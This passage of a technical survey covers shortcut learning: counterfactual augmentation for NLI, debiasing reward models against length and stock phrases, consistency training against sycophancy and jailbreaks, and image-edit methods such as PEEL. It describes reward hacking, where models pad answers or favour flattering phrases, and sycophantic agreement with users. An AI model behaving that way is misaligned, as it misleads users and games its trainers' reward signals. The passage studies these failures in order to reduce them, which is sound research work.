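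The variety of edits matters more than the number of edited examples. When Joshi and He held the number of examples at 1,400 and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy rose on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from different sources. When they added more examples with the usual mixture of edits, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Edited data was also less useful for a better pretrained model. BERT, an older model, scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data.

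Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found no advantage with a larger training set. They compared three training sets: 8,300 examples from the edited collection, 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and the 1,700 originals that crowdworkers had edited. On MultiNLI, training on the edited collection worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. The edited collection contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because a minimal edit repeats most of its original. If editing a sentence takes a crowdworker as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in collecting such edits for training.

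The edits can also strengthen a shortcut. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true hypothesis into a false one. Negation words already went with contradictions in SNLI, and this association was stronger in the crowdworkers' edits. A test by Naik and colleagues appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't change what the sentence asserts. When Huang and colleagues ran their models on it, the one trained on edits did worse than the models trained on either of the other sets. On the same test, Joshi and He measured 49.6% accuracy after training on edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. The linear model doesn't capture this problem because its edits change only the core features. A writer has to change a sentence's words to change its meaning, and those words can become cues themselves.

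More recent methods use language models to write more varied edits. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains several classifiers and treats the words important to most of them as the ones that determine the label. Words important to only a minority are suspected shortcuts. The method breaks a text into subject-predicate-object statements, alters those that determine the label, keeps those containing suspected shortcuts, and shuffles or drops some of the rest. A language model then writes a new text from these statements, so the new text doesn't have to resemble the original closely. COBA beat earlier augmentation methods in most of the paper's comparisons, but all the classifiers are likely to learn the easiest shortcuts. Unless a developer lists such a word by hand, the method treats it as one that determines the label and changes it along with the label, which preserves the spurious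 association.

### Upgraded, degraded and tied answers in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training. People compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns a score r for which the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the people in the comparisons usually preferred longer answers, the reward model may come to reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scored two explanations of why leaves change colour. It scored a long answer with bold text and an invented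 "autumn hormone" higher than a short, correct one.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies label-flipping edits to this problem in a method called Crome, which doesn't require anyone to specify the spurious attributes. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to the question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to score the improved answer above the original, and the original above the degraded one.

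These pairs alone leave a gap, because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. The reward model could then learn to reward either. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, in which the two answers should tie. Writing d for the difference between their scores, the loss on a tied pair is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

Its slope is σ(d) − ½, so training pushes the scores together whenever they differ, and the loss is lowest at d = 0.

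Srivastava and colleagues create most of the neutral pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so neither deserves a higher score, regardless of length or formatting. If a clear, long answer beat a vague, short one under the original question, the two tie under the new one, and a model that always rewards length will wrongly score the longer answer higher. These ties discourage a general preference for length, but a flexible model could still fit both kinds of pair by rewarding length only when the answer is on topic.

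The researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. They compared Crome with ordinary training and an earlier augmentation method called RRM. One version of each model compares two answers directly, and another scores each answer separately.

| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
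|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Direct comparison, RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Direct comparison, Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Separate scores, RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores, Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

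Most of the gain over RRM is in safety. On hard chat, the version with separate scores did worse than RRM.

reWordBench tests invariance more directly by applying 23 changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better than the other models on 21 of them. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% relative to the unaltered pairs, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers from a language model, and GPT-4 compared the picks. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary model's 21.9%, with ties in the rest.

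Srivastava and colleagues also tried other neutral pairs, such as an answer and its paraphrase, or the better answer and a version of the worse one rewritten to have the better answer's content but keep its own style. Adding any kind of neutral pair worked better than using upgrades and downgrades alone. The unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while the style-preserving rewrites did best on reWordBench, which is the closer test of whether a model ignores style. Unrelated questions have the practical advantage that they require no new rewriting, which could accidentally change an answer's quality.

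### Making reward independent of length

Editing only the length of an answer is hard. Cutting a response from 100 words to 50 will usually remove something useful. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid edits altogether and penalise any statistical association between reward and length. They sort the answers into bins by length and compare the distribution of rewards in each pair of bins, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

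MMD(P, Q) = max over g of (E_P[g] − E_Q[g])²

Here g ranges over a set of smooth functions, so the MMD is large if any of them has a very different average in the two bins. With a suitable set of functions, it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The training loss is then

preference loss + λ Σ over bins j, k of MMD(rewards in bin j, rewards in bin k)

This *unconditional* version requires the same rewards at every length. A *conditional* version compares rewards across lengths separately for preferred and rejected answers.

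Veitch and colleagues show that the choice between the unconditional and conditional penalties depends on how the association arose. In their film review example, the rating causes the text. If horror films in the data have higher ratings than romantic comedies, a predictor that correctly infers ratings from reviews will predict higher ratings for horror films. The unconditional penalty would discourage this correct difference. Among films with the same rating, however, an invariant predictor gives the same distribution of predictions for both genres, so it incurs no conditional penalty.

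The reverse holds for the helpfulness votes, where the text is the cause and the type of product is a confounder. If a predictor ignores sentiment, its predictions are independent of sentiment across all reviews. But among reviews with the same number of votes, those with weaker text are probably book reviews, because book buyers vote generously, and book reviews tend to be positive. Low predictions therefore go with positive sentiment within this group, and the conditional penalty would penalize an invariant model. If selection rather than a common cause created the association, and the association is purely spurious, the conditional penalty is right again.

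This may explain the results of Wang and colleagues' test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In 80% of their training examples, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right.", and in the other 20% the rejected answer did. They trained a language model with each reward model, sampled 50 answers to each test question, and counted the questions for which all 50 contained the phrase.

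| Reward model | Questions where every answer had the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The experimenters decided where to put the phrase based on which answer was preferred, so the label caused the spurious feature, as in the film reviews. Any reward model that scores good answers above bad ones will therefore give higher average scores to answers with the phrase, and the unconditional penalty discourages this difference. However, the test measures a verbal habit more than sycophancy in the usual sense, because the user's suggested answer in these prompts was always correct.

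The causal argument does not always predict which penalty gives the best accuracy. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues selected reviews so that the positive ones all mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. Because the reviews were selected by label, the argument again favours the conditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, this penalty raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned a concept from about 70% to over 97%. On film reviews, it reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, while the unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88%. They leave this trade-off between bias and accuracy for future work.

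For length, they report that both penalties balanced answer quality and length better than subtracting points for each extra word. Neither penalty guarantees invariance, because independence in the data does not determine what would happen if the feature changed, as Fawkes and Evans showed. When length is binned, the reward can also still rise with length inside each bin.

Correcting for length can also go too far. Shinoda and colleagues tested an existing method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. It raised one reward model's accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the better answer had the plainer style. But accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer had the richer style, because the corrected model now preferred plain answers. Their own method finds the internal units whose activity tracks length, bold text, exclamation marks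 and two other features, and fixes those units at typical values. This didn't reverse the model's preference, but it barely changed its accuracy, which was 49.0% on the first kind of pair and 89.0% on the second.

### Separating the reward model's internal features

An MMD penalty requires a named shortcut. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a model designed to avoid this requirement. CausalRM splits the network's internal summary of a question and answer into two parts. It computes the reward only from the part meant for core features, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second small network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and the training reverses its gradient so that the main network learns to make this prediction fail. A third component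 must reconstruct the original summary from both parts together, so that neither ends up empty.

On mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the average normalised reward across groups. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with an MMD penalty on length and 0.12 for ODIN, a reward model with a separate output for length. CausalRM was also more accurate than the model with the MMD penalty on unfamiliar problem sets (85.6% against 83.6%). Because each length group contains different solutions, the comparison tests whether reward is independent of length, not how it would change if one solution became longer.

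In a sycophancy test similar to that of Wang and colleagues, they put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, and before 30% of each in testing.

| Reward model | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

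On the familiar data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points relative to training without the phrase, and CausalRM lost 1.7.

Nothing in the objective identifies which predictive features are core, so it is not obvious why the method works this well. In the training data, length and stock phrases predict people's preferences, as does good content. An adversary that removes everything predictive from one part of the summary does not distinguish between them, and could push the shortcut into the part that feeds the reward. The limit on that part's information may counteract this if the shortcut adds little information beyond the content. The components do matter in practice. Removing the adversary raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13, and removing the information limits on both parts cut accuracy in the phrase test from 70.6% to 46.0%, below chance.

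### Consistency training against sycophancy

Language models can also learn directly to ignore a cue in the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) add an irrelevant cue to a plain question, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. They train the model to behave on the altered prompt as it does on the plain one, so no one has to supply the correct answer. This is the paired consistency used for images, except that the model's behaviour on the plain prompt is a fixed target.

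The output-level version, which Chua and colleagues introduced, first records the model's own response to the plain prompt. It then trains the model to produce that response to the altered prompt, with the ordinary loss for predicting text. The activation-level version works on the vectors that the network passes from layer to layer at each position in the text. It minimises

average over positions t and layers l of ‖h_t,l(altered prompt) − h⁰_t,l(plain prompt)‖²

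where h is the vector in the model during training and h⁰ is the vector in the original model. Matching every position made training unstable, so the loss covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Before training any model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the vectors from the plain prompt into the network while it read the altered one. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the vectors at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%, so the loss covers all layers.

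They trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a broad exam in the same format. The table gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed by accuracy on the unaltered exam.

| Model | Resisted: before | Resisted: output-level | Resisted: activation-level | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: output-level | Accuracy: activation-level |
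|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two versions did about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the activation-level version barely reduced sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Using Gemini's own responses as training targets mattered a great deal. Training it on responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead reduced its resistance to sycophancy to 81.4% and its accuracy to 66.4%.

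Training methods with similar results could change the network's internals in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output-level training made the responses to the two prompts more alike but moved the prompts' internal vectors further apart. A network's output can therefore become less sensitive to a cue that the network still represents internally.

The user's suggestion was wrong in both training and testing, so a model could score well by learning either to ignore the suggestion or to avoid whatever the user suggests. The unaltered exam would not distinguish these two behaviors, but testing with correct suggestions would.

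Something like this may have happened in the paper's other experiment, on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. Output-level training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. Every training example paired a wrapped request with a refusal, so the model could also have fit the data by refusing every wrapped request. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with normal answers would fix this. They also note that the method copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt, so a model that already behaves badly on plain prompts will learn to behave badly more consistently.

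## What happens when the edits miss a shortcut or damage the label

Training on edited data works only if the edits vary the shortcuts that matter and leave the core feature unchanged. The *coverage* of the available edits is the set of shortcuts they vary. A *false accept* is an edit that the trainer keeps as label-preserving even though it changed the core feature. Edits that randomise only some of the shortcuts cause a different problem from the incomplete text edits described above. They can lower accuracy on inputs where an unedited shortcut points to the wrong label.

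### Fixing one shortcut at a time

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset called UrbanCars to study two shortcuts at once. Each image shows a car against a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

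In one test, Li and colleagues discarded training images until each kind of car appeared equally often with each kind of object. This removes the correlation between object and label, much as randomising the object would, but leaves the one between background and label. They also balanced the backgrounds instead, leaving the objects correlated with the label. The table gives accuracy on data like the training data, and on test images where the background, the object or both point to the wrong kind of car.

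| Training | Like training data | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Objects balanced | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Backgrounds balanced | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 51.6% | 91.8% | 10.1% |
| Augmentation of Chang and colleagues | 96.8% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 77.4% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

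Balancing the objects helped on images where only the object is misleading, but cut accuracy from 82.3% to 32.9% on images where only the background is misleading. Balancing discarded about nine-tenths of the training images, which may explain part of the drop. But a method that keeps every image and gives more weight to the worst-performing group had a similar effect, cutting accuracy to 64.3%. The name Whac-a-Mole refers to the arcade game because suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another.

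The evidence that augmentation does the same is more mixed. CutMix, a generic method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another, made the network much less accurate on images with misleading backgrounds. The method of Chang and colleagues lowered accuracy on those images by only 1.5 points, or about four test images, and greatly improved it on images where both shortcuts were misleading.

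Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained a network's last layer on images with altered textures or swapped backgrounds. After retraining, adding the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before. But ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point difference is three images. The overall loss of accuracy from the watermark hardly changed.

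Last Layer Ensemble, a proposed remedy, trains a separate final layer on each kind of edited image. Another layer estimates which kind of edit a test image most resembles and weights the final layers' outputs accordingly. The trainer has to know the shortcuts in advance. On ImageNet, a single final layer trained on all the edits together also beat ordinary training on all five measures of shortcut use, so much of the benefit seems to come from addressing all the known shortcuts at once.

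### An additive rule for partial coverage

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work. Alavi supplies one for a linear model, extending the example with one shortcut. Each feature has a weight s that measures how strongly it pulls the prediction. Given the label, the features are independent, and the trainer randomises every covered shortcut in every training input. For a group of inputs whose core feature is intact, the margin is then

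M = s(core) + Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that disagree)

The model classifies the group correctly if M is positive. Shortcuts that the edits cover drop out of the sum. The same rule holds for logistic regression with unlimited data, where s is the log-odds weight, and for the maximum-margin solution on noiseless data, where s is the square of the feature's size.

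Suppose the core feature has weight 1 and each of two shortcuts has weight 2. A shortcut is *flipped* in a group if it points to the wrong label there.

| Covered | Neither flipped | First flipped | Second flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +5 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Second shortcut | +3 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Both shortcuts | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Before any edits, the model correctly classifies the group where only the first shortcut is flipped, because the core and the second shortcut together outweigh the first (1 + 2 − 2 = +1). With the second shortcut covered, the first outweighs the core, and the model gets this group wrong (1 − 2 = −1). The worst group, where both shortcuts are flipped, improves from −3 to −1 but is still misclassified. Worst-group accuracy therefore stays at zero, and the model now fails on two groups instead of one.

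In general, covering a shortcut of weight s makes the model stop classifying a group correctly if the shortcut agreed with the label in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than s. The first shortcut's weight is 2 both before and after the covering, so the Whac-a-Mole effect can appear in the accuracies even if the model relies on the remaining shortcut no more than before.

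In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut is flipped. The margin there is the core's weight minus the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts, so it rises with each shortcut covered. Covering only some of the shortcuts is enough if the core outweighs all the uncovered ones together. For example, if the core has weight 3 and the shortcuts have weights 4, 2 and 0.5, covering the first is enough because the other two add up to 2.5. Covering the heaviest shortcuts first makes the margin positive with the fewest edits.

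Alavi tested the rule on the bird photographs with two shortcuts, a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%, while covering only the background raised it to 93.4% and covering only the watermark raised it to 85.8%. Accuracy in the individual groups changed as predicted. In the group where only the watermark misleads, covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. In the group where only the background misleads, covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2%. These drops are far smaller than those on UrbanCars because the pretrained network recognises birds well.

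Partial coverage helped much less on the cat and dog images with four artificial shortcuts, where the network learned the animals from scratch and each shortcut influenced its predictions more than the animal did. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.3% with zero, one, two and three shortcuts covered, and 70.9% with all four. In groups where one shortcut matched the label and an uncovered one was flipped, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when Alavi covered the matching shortcut.

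When the pictures contained eight shortcuts, edits that covered four of them did not help the network resist the other four. On groups where only some of those other four were flipped, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

### False accepts

Suppose an edit meant to replace the background also turns a landbird into a waterbird, and the trainer keeps the label "landbird". The core feature, the bird itself, then disagrees with the label in that example. Shortcuts that the edits randomise carry no information about the label, but any shortcut the edits miss still agrees with the label as often as before. Keeping such damaged examples can therefore make the core feature look less reliable than the missed shortcut.

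Let p be the probability that the core agrees with the label, and let δ be the share of false accepts among the training edits. The probability falls to

p(δ) = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

and the core's log-odds weight falls with it. Let R be the total weight of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). In the logistic model, every group stays correct only while δ is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

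If the core feature is always right and the edits leave one shortcut uncovered, δ* is how often that shortcut disagrees with the label. For example, if a watermark is wrong 10% of the time, the false-accept rate can reach 10% before the watermark becomes more reliable than the core feature.

Covering more shortcuts leaves more room for errors. Alavi simulated a core feature that is right 95% of the time, with a weight of 2.94, and five shortcuts with weights of 2.5, 1.5, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The simulation covered the shortcuts with the largest weights first.

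| Shortcuts covered | Weight left uncovered | Highest tolerable share of false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | none |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 24.3% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 39.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% |

The simulated models failed within about one percentage point of these values wherever the test could locate the limit.

False accepts are most dangerous if the model fits every training example. Suppose a false accept is labelled "landbird" but shows a waterbird, and it has a watermark that otherwise appears only with landbirds in training. A model that fits this example while ignoring the background has learned to answer "landbird" for a waterbird with that watermark. It will then misclassify every genuine waterbird that carries the watermark, which is the group where the shortcut missed by the edits points to the wrong label.

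In a simulation with 1,000 noiseless training points, a single false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. Penalising large weights made training tolerate some false accepts, up to 30 at the strongest setting. The result also requires the uncovered shortcut to agree with the label in every genuine training example. One real counterexample gives the core feature some weight again, though not necessarily enough to outweigh the shortcut.

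On the bird photographs, Alavi produced false accepts by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. With only the background covered, 5% false accepts cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below the 66.5% of ordinary training. In test images where Alavi swapped the birds, the share of predictions that followed the bird also fell, from 90% to 18%. A network trained to fit every example had an even lower worst-group accuracy of 47.2%.

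With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, the network reached 85.9% accuracy with the paired-consistency penalty and 96.9% without it. The penalty trains the network to make the same prediction for an image and its edited copy, which is wrong when the copy shows a different bird.

### Where deep networks differ from the linear model

For the birds, Alavi calculated in advance a tolerance of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Both figures were too high. The calculation assumed classes of equal size, but only 21% of the training images belong to the smaller class. An uneven split biases the model toward the larger class, which reduces the margin for the smaller one. Accounting for this lowers the tolerances to 3% and 21%, which fit the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing them.

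In the linear model, worst-group accuracy stays high until the false accepts pass the threshold and then collapses. In the network trained on cats and dogs, with all four shortcuts covered, it declined gradually, from 73.3% with no false accepts to 54.7% with 30% false accepts.

The rule also predicts that if the edits already cover all of a group's flipped shortcuts, covering one more makes no difference to that group. In the experiment, such groups lost 8.5 points on average, and 24.5 points when the newly covered shortcut was the last one. The rule assumes an intact core, but this network often misidentified the animals and had been getting the right answer from shortcuts that agreed with the label, as in the one-shortcut example.

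In the linear model, covering one shortcut changes the weights of the others at most by a common factor. One of the five networks behaved differently. At first it barely used the faint grating, and randomising the grating shifted its margin by only 0.08 on average. After Alavi covered the other three shortcuts and retrained the network, the average shift rose to 2.97, so the network had taken up the grating in place of the old shortcuts. Gradient starvation could explain this, if the stronger shortcuts had kept the network from learning the grating.

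With only half of the training images edited, all four shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, the network trained to fit every example reached 69.7% in the worst group, while the one with weight decay reached only 21.0%. The covered shortcuts still predict the label in the unedited half, and the network with weight decay went back to using them. Alavi had expected networks that fit every example to be more fragile, and they mostly were when every image was edited but the edits covered only some of the shortcuts.

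### Choosing and auditing the edits

Alavi's procedure for choosing edits, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), starts from an ordinarily trained network and a list of candidate edits. It repeats four steps:

1. Apply each candidate edit to held-out images and let an automatic validator discard those that seem to have changed the label.
2. Measure how far each edit moves the network's margin on average, and keep those that move it significantly more than harmless edits such as a horizontal flip.
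3. Check 50 accepted images for each remaining edit, and drop the edit if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%.
4. Retrain the network with all the edits kept so far, and stop when no new edit passes.

Measuring the change in the margin finds shortcuts more reliably than counting changed predictions. In the example with weights 1, 2 and 2, flipping one shortcut when both agree with the label lowers the margin from 5 to 1 but doesn't change the prediction. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog pictures, a version that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five runs. The margin test found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 71.2%.

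On the birds with two shortcuts, PEEL selected the background and the watermark and reached 98.2% worst-group accuracy, the same as when Alavi specified them. The edit that swaps the bird also changed the margin a lot, but PEEL rejected it because all 50 audited images were bad. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell to 85.6%. Applying random edits from the library gave 76.3%. Larger pretrained networks needed the edits too. Across six networks, ordinary training gave between 54.7% and 85.4%, and PEEL gave between 97.1% and 99.4%.

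PEEL also computes an upper bound on the network's error under the edits it kept. The bound adds the error on ordinary data to the rate at which accepted edits change predictions, with allowances for false accepts and sampling error. On the birds, the bound was 7.8–8.9% and the measured error was 1.6–1.8%. The bound assumes that the validator is not biased towards certain inputs, and it covers only one edit at a time. In one simulation, flipping each of two shortcuts separately gave errors of 32.5% and 28.0%, but flipping both together gave 100%. The bound does not account for shortcuts outside the list of edits.

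### Edits written by a generative model

PEEL needs a list of candidate edits and a way to carry them out. A second version, MD-PEEL, proposes candidates by comparing images that the network misclassifies or barely gets right with images that it classifies confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "a seaside setting". Each hypothesis becomes an instruction to add or remove something.

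This comparison can mislead because the images start with unusually high or low margins, and any large edit tends to move them back towards the average. The original test accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another. After Alavi required each edit to have a larger effect than its placebo, none of the placebos passed, while the real shortcuts still passed.

Alavi ran MD-PEEL in two ways. In the first, a language model matched each hypothesis to the benchmark's exact edits, which tests whether the method can select the right edit but not whether it can produce one. In the second, an image generator made the edits. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Spawrious, which has two versions, is a set of dog pictures in which the location is the shortcut.

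| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | none available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | none available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | none available | 46.5% |

The generated edits mostly failed by changing too little. On the bird and car datasets, they damaged the object in at most 0.3% of training images, but only 14–43% of the test edits that the validator accepted actually changed the background.

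Alavi concludes that the editor, not discovery, is the bottleneck. The results on birds with two shortcuts largely support this. Discovery for the generated edits found the background but never the watermark, which no editor that Alavi tried could reliably add or remove anyway. Exact edits to the background alone reached 93.4%, so most of the gap between 78.9% and 98.0% comes from backgrounds that the generator failed to change.

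The rate of damage was low because the successful editor redrew only the area outside the object. An editor free to redraw the whole picture altered the object in 75–81% of its edits, and the validator accepted many of these. Depending on the dataset, 38–81% of the accepted edits were false accepts, far more than partial coverage can tolerate.

On CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for hair colour, the generator cannot preserve hair colour as easily, because hair and face are close together and both change when it redraws a person. In one run, the audit flagged 11 of 33 gender edits for changing the hair colour or the person, so gender edits were rejected altogether. Training on the remaining edits, which involved beards and sports stadiums in the background, lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs, no edit passed the audit, so the network did not change.

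Alavi also trained a second network to find the edits that most change the classifier's predictions. It learned to paint over the object, which changes predictions very effectively. The validator, CLIP, accepted 79% of the edits that destroyed the animal in the cat and dog pictures and 92% of those that altered the bird. With a perfect validator, the second network found almost no usable edits. The method did not reliably improve on ordinary training with either validator.

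Discovery was less useful for text. HANS is a test of language inference in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of agreement often fails. MD-PEEL proposed edits to style and sentence complexity but never to word overlap, and training on them raised the score from 59.0% to 62.8%. Training on all twelve kinds of rewrite, without selection, gave 64.7%. A method designed with knowledge of the overlap shortcut reached 69.8%.

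### Shortcuts that nobody can see

Looking at a network's mistakes helps only if a person or a model can describe what the images have in common, and camera and compression traces would not appear in a caption. To test whether networks learn to use camera traces, Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from the web. They chose the photographs so that camera settings correlated with subject matter more strongly in one set than in a random sample, and less strongly in another. Networks trained on the set with the stronger correlation were the most easily affected by the type of camera and the worst at recognising what the pictures showed.

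Training on generated images does not avoid the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all saved with the same compression settings. Differences in compression and resizing still disrupted it about as much as they disrupted a network trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces of such processing from its own training data. Editing training images with a generator could therefore add this kind of shortcut while removing a visible one.

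Reducing a network's sensitivity to one invisible shortcut can also reduce its sensitivity to others. When Stojnić and colleagues tied compression settings to the labels, the network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of the camera. When they reduced its sensitivity to compression, its sensitivity to the other two fell as well. They did this by adding a linear layer to a trained network and training the layer to stop a classifier from predicting the compression setting. The table compares this layer with the combination of blur, colour changes and greyscale described earlier. Distraction by compression is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the comparison images that share a test image's compression setting come from other classes instead of its own. Distraction by camera is measured similarly.

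| Network | Accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| With extra augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| With added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| With both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The layer made the network less distracted by camera traces, although it was trained only on compression labels. Stojnić and colleagues note that this contradicts the Whac-a-Mole result, but the two findings may be compatible. Alavi's rule treats shortcuts as separate features, each with its own edit, whereas compression, resizing and camera traces are all in the fine detail of the pixels. A method that suppresses this detail covers several of them at once, including some the trainer never thought of. The measurements also differ. Stojnić and colleagues measured how much each trace distracts the network, while the additive rule concerns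 accuracy on groups where an uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label. That accuracy can fall even when the network has not become more sensitive to the uncovered shortcut.

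## Penalising the input gradient on features marked as irrelevant

An explanation penalty adds a term to the loss instead of editing the training data. Ross and colleagues compute this term from the input gradient. For each image, the gradient has one number per pixel, and together these numbers give the best linear approximation of the network near that image.

The input gradient is also fast to compute, which matters because each training pass recomputes the explanation for every example. LIME, a popular alternative, explains a prediction by altering parts of the input many times and fitting a simple model to the results. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds per Decoy MNIST image and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images once would take about a day with LIME and about three seconds with gradients.

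### The three-part loss

The trainer supplies a mask A, in which A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Let y_nk be 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ_nk be the network's probability for that class. The loss is

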